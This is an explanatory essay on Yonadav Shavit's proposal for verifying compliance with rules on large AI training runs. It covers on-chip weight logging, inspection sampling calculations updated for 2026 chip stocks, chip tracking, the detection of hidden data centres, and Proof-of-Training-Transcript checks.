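# Shavit's "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" as a template for research on verifying AI training

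## The problem the paper poses and how it divides the work

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way to check whether companies and states follow agreed rules on training large AI models. Shavit, then a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, posted the paper on 20 March 2023 and revised it at the end of May. It reports no experiments. It starts from a political aim, that governments should be able to enforce such rules at home and verify each other's compliance with a treaty, and works back to the technical problems that would have to be solved first. Shavit's doctoral thesis was on the same subject, according to Shavit's profile at MATS, a research-mentoring programme. Shavit later joined OpenAI's policy staff.

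### Training runs, chips and fingerprints

The models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A training run sets those numbers. The computers feed the network a batch of data, measure the error in its predictions, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with the next batch, thousands or millions of times. Before the run, the developer chooses its settings, such as the size of each adjustment and the shape of the network. The run produces a file of weights, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can use the model without repeating the training. Using a finished model is called inference.

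Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOPs, the number of individual arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it performs. The similar abbreviation FLOPS stands for a chip's speed in operations per second. Lennart Heim, then a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from June 2023, that he had fought with newspapers over the word. Here, FLOPs always means the total count.

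Chinchilla is a language model that the AI laboratory DeepMind described in March 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out how best to spend a fixed budget of computation. They concluded that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. Chinchilla was their test of this, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of training data. A standard approximation puts the cost C of a run at six FLOPs for each of its N parameters and each of its D tokens:

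$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23}$$

That is close to the 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs used to train Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, yet Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. A limit on parameters would therefore have treated the weaker model as the more serious concern. It would have been better to limit FLOPs, which would have treated the two models alike, but that would still have missed that the same amount of compute now produced a more capable model.

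A single chip would take too long to do this much work. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what a good data-centre chip of the period sustained, it would need about 180 years. A thousand chips would need a little over two months, provided they exchanged results fast enough to act as one machine. AI chips have the fast connections this requires, unlike the graphics cards in gaming computers. Shavit's design relies on this difference to leave consumer devices alone and monitor only AI chips, which a large training run must use in bulk.

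Hashes and signed firmware, two tools from computer security, come up throughout. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, the slightest change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file or construct a second file that matches it. If a developer hands over the hash of some secret data today and reveals the data to a checker next year, the checker can therefore confirm that the data wasn't switched in between. Firmware is the low-level software that controls a device, beneath the programs its owner runs. If the manufacturer signs the firmware with a secret key, and the chip loads only versions with a valid signature, the owner cannot quietly replace it. Shavit hopes to use signed firmware to make a chip keep records for someone other than its owner.

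### Two precedents

In October 2022 the United States cut China off from advanced AI chips, partly to hold back models that might be used for weapons development or human rights abuses. Curtis and Wyckoff, who summarised Shavit's proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue that this might have been unnecessary if China could have credibly committed to training only models with agreed capabilities. American companies could then have kept selling it chips. Nobody can test this, and restricting such models was only one purpose of the controls. Still, the example shows why a state might want to submit to inspection: it could offer proof of its restraint in exchange for benefits such as access to chips.

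Shavit's other precedent is nuclear safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the accounts on site. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a companion study from Stanford, Baker (2023) reviewed the record of such systems. The strongest version of each kind has had no known major failure, but it faced at most a few known attempts at serious violation, so the sample is small. Under weaker earlier systems, inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb while under inspection. Any scheme that examined only the AI chips a company chose to show would have the same gap, which is why Shavit's design extends to the supply chain.

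Baker judges overall that enough preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty to a level that arms controllers have managed before. A high priority is to develop a private, secure and affordable way to check hardware once an inspector has access to it. Shavit tries to describe what such a method would consist of.

### The Prover and the Verifier

The setting has two parties. The Prover trains models and wants to show that it follows the rules, and the Verifier checks whether it does. They may be a company and its regulator, or two rival states. Two states may also each play both roles, as the United States and Russia did when they inspected each other's missiles under the START treaty.

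Shavit assumes an opponent that cryptographers call a covert adversary, which will break a rule if it expects to keep looking compliant, but not otherwise. Shavit then asks what is the smallest set of checks the Verifier can demand of the Prover and still catch a violation with high probability.

Because the paper assumes that the Prover fears exposure, the Verifier doesn't need to make violations physically impossible or inspect every chip. A good enough chance of discovery will deter the Prover. For the same reason, the design can't stop a government that throws the inspectors out and trains in the open. The other parties would learn that something was wrong, and their response would be a matter for diplomacy.

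The rules that such a system could check are those that depend on what happened during training:

- how many FLOPs the run used in total;
- which data went into it, or stayed out;
- which settings and training methods the developer chose;
- how the resulting model scores on an agreed benchmark.

Baker gives examples of rules that states might write into a treaty. One would halt a large model's training once it reached a set score on an objective benchmark of offensive hacking. Another would require specific safety training for any large model used in an autonomous weapon. A record of the training cannot show whether people follow rules about how they use the finished model.

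Shavit also sets three requirements for a solution. Checking must not add much to the price of chips or of training. It must not reveal the Prover's weights, data or settings, which are trade secrets and sometimes state secrets. It must also work against a state that has its own money and laboratories and keeps the chips in its own buildings for years. Any one of these requirements would be easy to meet alone, and most of the difficulty comes from meeting all three at once. For example, a Verifier who copied every file and repeated every run on its own machines would be hard to fool, but this would double the cost of training and give the Verifier a copy of the model.

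### From the chip to the supply chain

The design intervenes in three places. On the chip, firmware occasionally saves a weight snapshot, a copy of whatever part of the model sits in that chip's memory at the time, and logs its hash. At the data centre, the Prover keeps a training transcript for every model: the data in order, the settings and the intermediate weights. In the supply chain, the Verifier follows AI chips from the few factories that make them, so that it knows who owns how many. Shavit joins these into a chain of guarantees:

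1. Anyone who wants to train a large model in breach of the rules has to use chips that the Verifier knows about.
2. Those chips log weight snapshots now and then, and for each one the Prover must report the log together with hashes of the transcript that accounts for it.
3. If the Prover hides the logs of all the chips in the run, the Verifier will in time inspect at least one of those chips, with high probability, and find a log that nobody reported.
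4. If the Prover reports the logs but supplies a false transcript, the procedure for checking transcripts exposes the forgery.
5. If the transcript is true, the violation is there to see in it.

Each way of cheating therefore leads either to discovery or to a refusal to cooperate, which Shavit would treat as auditors treat a company that won't open its books. But one weak step undermines the whole argument. If chips can leave the factory untracked, even the most careful transcript check is of little use, because the forbidden run will take place on those chips instead.

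### What makes it usable as a problem statement

Many writers on AI treaties say only that somebody would have to verify them. Shavit specifies who the opponent is and what it will and will not risk, sets a ceiling on cost and disclosure, and derives sub-problems whose solutions would together be enough for verification. These sub-problems are what matters most to a researcher. Someone who finds a reliable test for forged transcripts knows in advance which step it completes and what the other steps must supply, and can do the work without holding any view on the diplomacy. Critics who doubt the scheme can also say which of the five steps fails.

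Shavit claims only to isolate a set of open problems, and invites counter-proposals. The argument shows that the parts would be sufficient together, not that each is necessary, so a better idea can replace any one of them without undermining the others.

Some of the problems Shavit leaves to other researchers concern the chip itself. AI chips run finished models and scientific simulations as well as training, so the system must be able to tell training from other workloads. Otherwise the Prover would have to account for logs unrelated to training, or could pass off training as something else. Even during training, a chip's memory holds data and intermediate results alongside the weights, all as unlabeled numbers. The firmware has to find the weights among them, possibly after the Prover has rearranged the memory to prevent this.

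Both sides must be able to trust the hardware. The Verifier must trust that the Prover's chips still log accurately, and the Prover must trust that the machines checking its transcripts don't leak them. Older chips lack this logging.

At the data centre the central problem is a transcript that is hard to forge. Shavit's name for the required procedure is Proof-of-Training-Transcript, and it extends an existing line of research, Proof-of-Learning, in which a developer shows that it did the work of training a model. Several further problems hang on it:

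- The obvious check is to repeat the whole run, at the full price of the original, so the Verifier needs something much cheaper.
- In online reinforcement learning the model learns from the results of its own actions, and the data come into being as the run proceeds. To repeat such a run faithfully the checker would also have to reproduce whatever the model was interacting with.
- A Prover who stayed under a size limit needs to show that the run was short. The weights alone do not settle this, because a long run has a last stretch too, and a cheat could declare only that.

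The choice of threshold is partly technical and partly political. A low threshold would require the Verifier to look for runs that occupy few chips for a short time, while a high one would miss dangerous models, and more of them each year as developers learn to do more with the same computation. Baker adds that the threshold would therefore need regular revision. Curtis and Wyckoff point to models that don't need to be large, such as those for facial recognition or weapons targeting, and to the ease of copying an illegal model once it exists. Both gaps result from the decision to watch only large training runs, so better engineering within the scheme would not close them.

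### Reception in 2023

People in AI safety responded warmly to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) early on. In an April 2023 post preserved by an aggregator, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called it the best AI governance proposal that came to mind. By the third quarter of that year, it was the opening text for the week on international agreements in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a course reading list. It is also listed among the resources for Heim's interview with 80,000 Hours, in which Heim said the field lacked technical people and named "proof of learning, proof of non-learning" among the questions they could take up.

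Sceptics objected to the hardware and the transcripts. Academic teams regularly break chips that manufacturers sell as secure, so a log is weak evidence if its owner can reach it with laboratory equipment. Shavit had defined what a transcript check must achieve but had not supplied a protocol that provably achieves it, and the general-purpose cryptographic proofs of 2023 would have slowed training by orders of magnitude. Shavit had listed trustworthy hardware and transcripts as open problems, so these objections are estimates of how hard those problems are. Others asked which regulator would have the legal power to require such measures, which is outside the paper's scope.

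The first follow-up came four months after Shavit's paper, in July 2023, when Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud addressed the transcript problem with experiments in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* still listed on-chip weight logging and Proof-of-Training-Transcript as work to be done, with the logging one to five years away and the proof one to three.

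## Logging, sampling and inspecting the chips

Large networks do not fit in the memory of one AI chip, so developers split them across several. Each chip in a training run holds one part of the model, called a shard, which contains millions or billions of weights, and updates it after every batch of data. At any moment in the run, each chip's memory therefore contains an up-to-date part of the model, which Shavit's weight snapshots capture.

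### From memory to log

On every clock cycle, the firmware has a very small chance of interrupting the chip. When it does, the chip pauses briefly and sends a copy of its shard of the weights to the ordinary processor beside it, which saves the copy in the Prover's long-term storage. The firmware also hashes the copy. It can store the hash in on-chip memory that only it can write to, which suits a data centre cut off from the internet, or it can sign the hash with the chip's private key and send it to a server that the Verifier trusts. In that case, the chip waits for a receipt before resuming work. The Verifier sees no weights at this stage, but it can later ask the Prover for the shard behind a particular hash.

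Snapshots of a chip's memory have to happen at random times, because a Prover who knew the schedule could arrange for the memory to hold something harmless. They also have to be rare, because the chips in a training run work in step, and when one freezes the others may have to wait for it. Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot per chip every ten days on average.

All of this depends on the chip running the right firmware. Chipmakers would have to sign only versions that log, and the chips would have to refuse older versions that don't. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, once used a similar lock to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. Rival states would also have to worry that a chipmaker might collude with the Prover and build in a way to turn the logging off. Publishing the design of the chip's security core would help, since the Verifier's engineers could then check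 it for back doors.

The firmware must also find the weights, which different training programs keep in different parts of memory. The chip could log the compiled program and the memory regions said to hold the weights, so that the Verifier can later check that those regions did hold them. A more intrusive option is for a trusted server to approve each program before the chip will run it, much as Apple approves apps for the iPhone.

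What Shavit could not get around is that the firmware has no straightforward way to tell a training run from the other work that AI chips do, such as climate simulations. Schools and small research groups might also find the overhead prohibitive. Shavit therefore exempts some fraction of the chips until somebody finds a reliable test. This is a large concession. The Verifier can no longer conclude that the Prover trained no forbidden model, only that it trained none on the chips it agreed to have monitored, and must then bargain for a growing share of the rest. (Inference needs no exemption, since a finished model's weights also sit in memory and the chip can log them in the same way.)

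Software that recognises training from external signals, such as power draw and network traffic, might shrink the exempt fraction. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers using such data have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs in cooperative cloud data centres. But a Verifier would really need these classifiers only when an operator is trying to disguise training as something else, and nobody has systematically tested them in that case.

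Ansari, of the University of Chester, also rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale, from ready for deployment to speculative. The one most similar to weight logging is on-chip metering, in which a chip counts its own operations. Ansari puts it in the third class, "requires R&D", which means it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Metering and weight logging record different things, but both need a record on the chip that the chip's owner cannot falsify. Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip that Shavit uses as a yardstick, already has counters for operations and data traffic, but its designers meant them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips in use to have the feature. A programme that began now would finish between 2032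 and 2034.

### Why somebody has to look at the chip

Shavit thinks that for most companies, having chips sign their logs and send them in might be enough of a deterrent without physical inspections. Inspections matter more for states, which have both the laboratories and the time to attack the chips. Hardware security researchers generally accept that anyone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, and the owner could then make it sign false logs.

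Most such attacks, though, damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from a later inspection, especially if the manufacturer has sealed it in tamper-evident packaging. The design therefore only needs chips that nobody can break into without leaving a trace. Ansari argues for the same standard and compares it to nuclear safeguards. This is more realistic than requiring chips that nobody can break into at all, but it assumes that attackers won't find a method that leaves no trace. A single such method would defeat both the remote report and the inspection.

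The Verifier picks chips at random from the list of chips the Prover owns. An inspector travels to the data centre or, if the Prover prefers for security reasons, the Prover removes the servers' storage and ships them to a neutral site. The inspector first checks the chip's serial number against the list to confirm that it is the right chip and that the Prover hasn't sold it. The inspector then reads the hashes in the log, so that the Verifier can match them to the Prover's training transcripts, and finally looks for signs of tampering.

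### How many chips to inspect

Catching a single chip from a forbidden run is enough, so the Verifier only has to sample. Shavit works out the size of the sample as follows:

$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T}\cdot\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}, \qquad q = \left(1-e^{-fT_m}\right)\cdot\frac{H}{aTC}$$

- *s* is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period;
- *p* is the probability with which the Verifier wants to catch the run;
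- *H* is the size of the run in FLOPs;
- *a* is the number of FLOPs one chip can perform in a day;
- *T* is the length of the run in days;
- *C* is the number of chips the Prover owns (not the cost of a run, as in the formula for Chinchilla above);
- *f* is the average number of snapshots per chip per day;
- *T<sub>m</sub>* is the length of a monitoring period in days;
- *q* is the chance that a single inspection succeeds.

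A run of size *H* needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips, so the term *H*/(*aTC*) in the formula is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The bracketed term with the exponential is the chance that a participating chip logged at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. The product of these two chances is *q*. The logarithms give the number of inspections needed to reduce the chance that all of them fail to 1 − *p*, and the factor *T<sub>m</sub>*/*T* divides these inspections among the monitoring periods in the run.

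Training Chinchilla took 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day, so the run would take 6,667 H100-days, or 18.3 chips running for a year. If the Prover owns 100,000 chips, a random chip has a 0.0183% chance of being one of those used. At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip has a 95% chance of logging at least one snapshot in 30 days, so each inspection has a 0.0174% chance of success. To reach a 90% chance of detection, the Verifier needs about 13,300 inspections a year, or about 1,090 a month.

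The caption of Shavit's table of these results is misleading. It gives *T* = 30 days, but the figures can be reproduced only with a one-year run and a 30-day monitoring period. For 100,000 chips, rounding hides the difference. For a Prover with 1,000 chips, a 30-day run would give 118 inspections a year, but the table lists 132, the result for a 365-day run.

When the run uses a small fraction of the chips, the formula simplifies:

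$$\text{inspections per year} \approx 365\cdot\frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-p}}{1-e^{-fT_m}}\cdot\frac{aC}{H}$$

With the same values for *p*, *f* and *T<sub>m</sub>*, this comes to about 2.4 inspections for every run of size *H* that the Prover's chips could together complete in a year. The number of inspections is proportional to the number of chips times their speed, and inversely proportional to the size of the run. With the same 100,000 chips, the Verifier would need 24,300 inspections a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but only 60 to catch one of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Raising the probability of catching a run from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of inspections.

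The simplified formula doesn't depend on the length of the run, so a Prover gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Each inspection is less likely to include one of the run's chips, but the longer run goes through more rounds of inspection, and Shavit calculates that the two effects nearly cancel. Even making a run a hundred times longer lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%. Spreading the run over more chips doesn't help the Prover either. Each chip is then less likely to contain a snapshot, but there are more chips to find, and Shavit proves that the probability of detection never falls as a result.

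A snapshot from early in a run does not prove a violation, because the Prover could have stopped before reaching the limit *H*. The guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least 2*H*, in which the second *H* of training leaves evidence of a model over the limit. To be sure of catching every run above a given size, a Verifier has to put half that size into the formula and inspect twice as many chips.

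Several owners might also pool their chips, so that each contributes too few to stand out. Shavit proposes treating all the world's owners as one Prover, which is practical only for the largest runs. For a run of about 10²⁵ FLOPs, and 10 million chips worldwide that are each three times as fast as an H100, the Verifier would need about 232,000 inspections a year. If an inspector can handle 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The rate per inspector is a guess, and the comparison leaves out the work of checking the transcripts afterwards, but it suggests that inspection would need about as many inspectors as the IAEA has.

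### The same sum for 2026

The world's stock of AI chips is now close to what Shavit imagined. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts it at 20.2 million "chips", but the figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, which counts H100-equivalents sold through 2025. Epoch AI converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. The number of physical chips is therefore different, but this doesn't matter here because the simplified formula needs only the stock multiplied by the speed, and multiplying the number of H100-equivalents by the speed of an H100 gives that product.

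The table applies the formula to this stock, again assuming 90% detection, 0.1 snapshots a day and monthly monitoring. It uses Shavit's rate of 1,000 inspections per inspector. The last column shows how many H100s could finish such a run in a year at full speed.

| Run size *H* (FLOPs) | Inspections per year, worldwide | Inspectors | H100s for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 15,400 | 15 | 3,170 |
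| 10²⁵ | 154,000 | 154 | 317 |
| 10²⁴ | 1,540,000 | 1,540 | 32 |

These numbers are rough. Chipmakers have sold many more chips during 2026. The speed used here assumes 16-bit arithmetic, and if developers train at 8 bits, the chips run twice as fast and the number of inspections doubles. Counting only the chips in operation would reduce the number of inspections, since about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

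Which row matters depends on how much computation it takes to train a worrying model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The next day, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this count includes training after the initial phase, and called Kaplan's statement very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Someone replied that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may well have used more.

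The pessimism is only partly justified. A Verifier who set the threshold at 10²⁶ would have missed most of a leading laboratory's models that year. Lowering it to 10²⁵, where the European Union's AI Act already presumes systemic risk, would require ten times as many inspections, but 154 inspectors is still well below the nuclear agency's staff. Even at 10²⁴, where one of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would place its ban, the bureaucracy would be large but not impossible. The last column should worry a Verifier more, because the formula assumes that the Verifier can sample at random from all chips, and a few hundred or even a few thousand chips are easy to leave off a list.

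### The chip directory

Shavit's chip directory links the serial number of every AI chip to its owner. Tracking starts at the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with features small enough for efficient training, so monitors could count the chips that leave them. Other firms then cut and package the silicon, and whoever holds it at each step is responsible for anything that goes missing. The directory records the final buyer, and owners must update it when they resell or lose chips. The random inspections also test the directory's accuracy each time they check a serial number. No single Verifier could run all this, so Shavit gives the job to a consortium of governments.

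The plan still looks sound for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging of AI chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and one firm makes the lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production as a last resort.

Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that the chips already in use would limit how small a training run the system could detect. There were hundreds of thousands of them, many without the necessary security features, and governments might never locate some. The hope was that they would matter less as newer chips overtook them. Instead, the stock has grown to the equivalent of 20 million H100s, and the logging still hasn't been built. Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million of these that Epoch AI traced to a named company and 1.12 million that it attributed to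 China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller cloud companies, research institutions and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI's ownership figures don't cover where the chips are, so even those with known owners would still have to be located.

Smuggling can make a chip directory inaccurate. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise stresses that such figures are very uncertain because they extrapolate from the schemes that came to light. But even if the true number were one per cent of the estimate, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶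 FLOPs in under nine months, assuming they are about as fast as an H100. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale is a chance to divert the chip, so a directory would have to track every sale.

Location verification, which checks where a chip is after its sale, would help keep a directory accurate. Feldgoise and two colleagues assessed five kinds: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and automatic geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one form of geolocation, which times how long signals take to travel between the chip and trusted servers, met these criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing, although Feldgoise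 adds that signal timing has serious limitations. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location verification for exported AI chips. Location verification could support Shavit's logging but not replace it, because the Verifier cannot learn what a chip computes from its location.

### Hidden facilities

A Prover that keeps chips off the register must house them somewhere, and a Verifier can look for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, expect this search to fail first. They sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements by task: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips already outside it. Of the 34 kinds of measure they list, 15 concern the monitored chips, 11 the new ones and 8 the hidden ones. They then considered what happens to each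 task as a dangerous model takes less computation.

Monitoring known chips becomes more expensive but still works, because the Verifier watches each chip individually. Tracking new chips keeps working as long as a few companies make them all. Searching for hidden chips becomes less effective, because it relies on a facility looking unusual from outside, and small facilities don't. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a data centre draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that is conspicuous on a building of its size. At 1,000, its cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, the data centre fits in a 12-metre container. The number of places to search also rises, from between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts to between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

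The limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single open study of satellite images, which is thin evidence. The study's classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten say that intelligence agencies may do better. Public researchers are also improving. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites, up from the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten quote from an earlier version. But Epoch has concentrated on the largest sites, which most owners don't try to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out an actively hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

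A training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs takes about 3,200 H100s for a year at full speed, or 6,300 at half speed. Satellite images don't reliably reveal facilities of either size. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. So an undeclared site too small to spot could probably already train a model of that class, if its owner had the expertise and patience.

Koopmanschap and Barten caution that progress on detection may be harder to come by, so they do not conclude that researchers should work only on that. They also point out that if every new chip enters the register, the Verifier has to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement begins. After that, the hidden stock can only age. It may not age fast enough, though, because better algorithms let the same chips train more capable models every year.

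## Checking that a reported training run is the real one

An inspection gives the Verifier the hash of one weight snapshot, and the Prover must then account for the shard of weights that was hashed. The shard is useless on its own, since the Verifier knows neither the other shards nor how many there are, but it can identify the training run that produced it. Even at one bit per weight, a shard of a million weights has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible values, so two different runs will practically never produce the same one by chance. The training settings (including the random seed), the data and their order determine the weights at every step, apart from small hardware errors.

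Shavit therefore has the Prover supply a training transcript that leads to the logged shard. If a convincing false transcript is too hard to make, the Prover has to supply the true one, which contains the real data and settings. Shavit calls it plausible that faking a transcript is this hard, but doesn't prove it.

Rerunning the whole transcript would reveal the Prover's secrets, and Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The result also wouldn't match exactly, because chips round their sums slightly differently each time and the differences grow over a long run. Even a match wouldn't prove the transcript was real if the Prover had found a second one that ends at the same weights. In Shavit's simplest example of a false record, the Prover claims that the shard is the random starting point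 and that training had not yet begun.

### Rerunning short segments

Proof-of-Learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues devised in 2021 for disputes over who owns a model, avoids most of the cost. It works as follows:

1. During training, the developer records the settings and the order of the data, and saves a checkpoint (a full copy of the weights) every *k* updates.
2. The checker confirms that the first checkpoint looks random, as untrained weights should.
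3. The checker picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
4. For each pair, the checker loads the earlier checkpoint and trains it for *k* updates on the recorded data.
5. The segment passes if the result is within a small tolerance of the later checkpoint.

Hardware noise matters less here, because each rerun is short and starts from a reported checkpoint. Choi and colleagues use a version of the comparison that divides the error by the distance the weights moved:

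$$e=\frac{\lVert \hat W_i-W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert+\lVert W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert\right)}$$

*W<sub>i−1</sub>* and *W<sub>i</sub>* are the reported checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, *Ŵ<sub>i</sub>* is the result of the rerun, and the bars mean straight-line distance. The error *e* is 0 for a perfect match and is at most 2.

In a model with only two weights, a segment might start at (1.00, 2.00) and, according to the developer, end at (1.30, 2.40), a distance of 0.50. If the rerun ends at (1.31, 2.39), it is 0.014 from the reported point, so *e* is about 0.03 and the segment passes with a tolerance of 0.05. If the developer had secretly used other data, the rerun on the declared data might end at (0.80, 2.10). That is 0.58 from the reported point, so *e* is 1.6 and the segment fails. To set the tolerance, a checker can repeat an honest segment several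 times and measure how much the results vary. The tolerance has to be loose enough for honest developers to pass but tight enough to catch forgeries.

The method still takes a lot of compute to catch cheating that is concentrated in a few segments. Suppose a record has 18 segments and the checker reruns three at random, using a sixth of the compute of the original run. The checker has a 90% chance of picking at least one false segment if nine are false, but only a 17% chance if one is.

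Researchers have since forged records that pass the original Proof-of-Learning checks, and in 2023 Shavit knew of no version with a proof of security.

### Proof-of-Training-Transcript

Shavit needs a stricter protocol than Proof-of-Learning. In a Proof-of-Learning dispute, the forger is an outsider who has the finished weights and the data but doesn't know the order in which the developer used the data. This outsider also has no reason to forge if doing so takes more compute than training a model honestly. But a Prover who wants to hide a forbidden run already has the true transcript to work from, and might be willing to use twice the run's compute to avoid being caught.

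A Proof-of-Training-Transcript protocol consists of rules that the Prover follows when training and reporting, and a test *V* that the Verifier applies to a transcript and the weights it is supposed to explain. Shavit's definition has three conditions:

- **Acceptance.** A true transcript passes *V* with probability greater than 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
- **Cost of checking.** The protocol is *J*-efficient if *V* takes at most time *J*.
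- **Cost of forging.** It is *F*-hard if no procedure that starts from the true transcript can, in less than time *F*, produce a forgery that passes with probability greater than 1 − δ₂.

A transcript counts as forged only if it differs substantially from the true one, either in its data (by a set number of insertions and deletions) or in its settings, so the guarantee doesn't cover small misreports. The Verifier wants *J*, the compute needed to check a transcript, to be a small fraction of the compute used in the run, and *F*, the compute needed to forge one, to be many times the compute used in the run.

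Shavit doesn't say how large δ₂ should be. If it is small, the third condition rules out only forgeries that pass nearly every time, so a protocol that a forger could fool half the time would count as hard. For a related problem, Choi and colleagues use a safer condition, which requires the Verifier to reject every feasible forgery with probability at least 1 − δ₂, with δ₂ well below one half. Anyone trying to prove a protocol secure should start from their wording.

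Since the Verifier has only one shard, the Prover could try to invent a different model that contains it. Shavit expects, but does not prove, that this would be about as hard as forging a whole transcript, because the rest of the invented model would need a believable training history of its own and would have to feed the right values into the shard at every step.

### What helps the Verifier

Shavit suggests three aids. The first is to make the Prover generate the starting weights from a short seed with a public random-number generator, so that the Verifier can regenerate them later. The Prover then can't pass off trained weights as a random starting point. It also can't stay under a limit on FLOPs by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting from the previous one's final weights.

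The Prover can also commit to its settings and data before training starts, by having the chip's firmware log a hash of both. At that point the Prover doesn't know what weights the run will produce or when the chip will take a snapshot, so it can't prepare a false transcript that ends at the right shard.

Finally, the Verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The Prover has to submit its transcript before learning which tests the Verifier will run. Shavit assumes that the Prover fears exposure, so even an imperfect test may deter cheating if the Prover doesn't know what the test detects. But secrecy also makes the system harder for outsiders to evaluate.

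The Prover can't commit to its training data in advance in online reinforcement learning, because the data don't exist until the model has acted. It could log each batch as it arrives, but by then it knows the current weights and could choose or invent data to suit them. Choi and colleagues' protocol can handle data that arrive in large blocks, if the Prover commits to each block before training on it. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and neither does the most ambitious proposal of 2026, discussed below. This gap has become more serious since 2023 because developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning for their models' most advanced abilities.

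### The trusted cluster

The Prover must let somebody rerun its training without giving away the model. Shavit proposes using a trusted cluster, a small set of computers with no connection to the outside world. The Prover initially reports only hashes of its settings, checkpoints and data, and the Verifier chooses which segments to check. The Verifier then brings the hashes to the cluster and the Prover brings the files. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, reruns the segments, and compares the relevant part of the result with the logged shard. It has to compare weights rather than hashes, because the slightest hardware noise would give the rerun a completely different hash. The only output is "passed" or "failed". If the transcript passes, the cluster can also check it against the rules, for example by searching a sample of the data for banned material or by testing the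 finished model on a benchmark.

The Verifier must trust the cluster to compute correctly, and the Prover must trust that it can't send data out and keeps nothing afterwards. A neutral third party could run the cluster, or the two sides could guard it together. They may need a separate cluster for each type of AI chip, and some Provers may use hardware that a Verifier can't buy. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing this burden by having the Prover retrain a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints at shorter intervals, until the pieces are small enough for the Verifier to rerun.

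*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists small, mutually secured clusters of this kind among the things still to be built. It also calls for tests that can detect code and data designed to fool partial reruns, so the forgery problem was also unsolved in 2025.

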